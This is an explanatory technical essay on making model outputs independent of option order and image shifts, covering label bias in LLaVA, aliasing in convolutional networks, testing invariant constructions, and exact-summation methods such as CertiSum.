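Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured how much option labels affect the answers of LLaVA, an ordinary model that answers questions about pictures. They tested it on 191 questions, with the options in every possible order. When it chose a letter, it gave the same answer in every order for 17.3% of the questions. Scoring the text of the options instead raised this to 46.1%, and also removing the letters raised it to 61.3%. A program that needs a letter can let the model choose the text and then look up the matching letter in the displayed list.

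The guarantee still holds when labels belong to the options, like product codes that move with the products, but it fails when software numbers the options as they arrive, as with "Document 1" and "Document 2" above search results.

Words that refer to positions can make an answer wrong even when the guarantee holds. If a user asks Set-LLM why the first option is better than the second, the model has no information about which came first, so it must give the same answer for both orders. That answer is wrong for at least one order if the two orders call for different answers. An option that reads "both of the above" causes the same problem. Someone editing a prompt template may not know that a proof depends on it.

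### Pixels that the network skips

Image networks lose some of their symmetry when they shrink an image to save computation. For example, keeping every second pixel of the row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, starting with the first, gives 1, 1, 1. If the row is first shifted by one place, with the last pixel moving to the front, the same step gives 0, 0, 0. Averaging over positions at the end of the network can't undo this.

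In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver and co-authors measured how quickly a network's output departs from equivariance as its input starts to move. They linked many of the errors to *aliasing*, which occurs when a signal has detail too fine for its pixel grid. Shrinking an image can cause aliasing, and so can functions such as ReLU, which create sharp corners in a smooth signal. A convolutional network that is equivariant in theory can therefore have a measurable equivariance error in practice.

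Chaman and Dokmanić (2021), in *Truly Shift-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks*, repaired the shrinking step by choosing pixels according to their content. In the example, the program keeps either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered pixels, whichever set has the larger values overall, and gets 1, 1, 1 from both rows. This is canonicalization inside a layer, and the network gives a picture and its shifted copy the same label even before training. The guarantee covers only whole-pixel shifts that wrap around the edge. A real camera movement brings new pixels into view and rarely shifts the picture by a whole number of pixels. Also, when the two sets are almost tied, a little noise can change the choice.

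### Checking the program

A construction that works for any weights is easy to test because the weights don't need training. A tester can give a small version of the network random weights and compare its outputs for all 24 orders of four options. Random weights may expose an error better than trained ones, since a trained model may have learned to ignore the order that a faulty mask reveals.

Raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits separates faults from rounding, because differences due to rounding shrink enormously while those due to a leftover label or a wrong mask stay about the same. This test could be used to investigate the 0.11% of answers that still changed in Amit's experiment. A passing test covers only the inputs, hardware and software that the tester used. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) note that software chooses between versions of a calculation according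 to the input size and the hardware, and that tests which tolerate small differences can accept faulty versions.

Exact arithmetic makes a sum independent of the order in which its terms are added. CertiSum does this for training in a 4-bit number format, whose products are whole multiples of a small unit. If the absolute values of the products in a sum add up to less than 2²⁴ units, every partial sum fits into a 32-bit number without rounding, so any order gives the same result. CertiSum certifies ordinary sums with a quickly computed upper bound on that total and recomputes the others exactly. Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia processors and got identical results. CertiSum lengthened a training step by 11.8–60.5% on larger inputs, whereas older order-free methods could make a matrix multiplication up to 16 times slower.

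Other systems add numbers in one fixed order, whatever the batch size. This makes answers repeatable without making them invariant, because reordered options still enter the sum in a new order:

| Remedy | Same prompt, busier server | Same options, new order |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | Rarely differs | Rarely differs |
| Fixed order of additions | Same | Can differ |
| Exact sums | Same | Same |
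| Sorting the options in advance | Can differ | Same at equal server load |

The last column assumes a model like Set-LLM, except in the bottom row, which applies to any model. Exact summation gives the same result in every order only if the terms stay the same. In the 4-bit format, each block of 32 neighbouring numbers shares one scale, so if a block spans several options, reordering the options can change the numbers before they are added.

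A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof, could confirm that the argument for Set-LLM has no gaps. But if the proof treats the model's numbers as real numbers, the confirmed theorem would be one that Park and colleagues have shown to fail for ordinary computer arithmetic. A proof about the running program would also have to cover rounding, the tokenizer, the template and the sampler.

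None of these checks tests whether the answer is right. Without letters, LLaVA gave the same answer in every order for 61.3% of the questions, but Cheng and colleagues found that it was right in every order for only 28.3%. It gave the same wrong answer every time on the remaining 33%, which is more than half of the questions it answered consistently.
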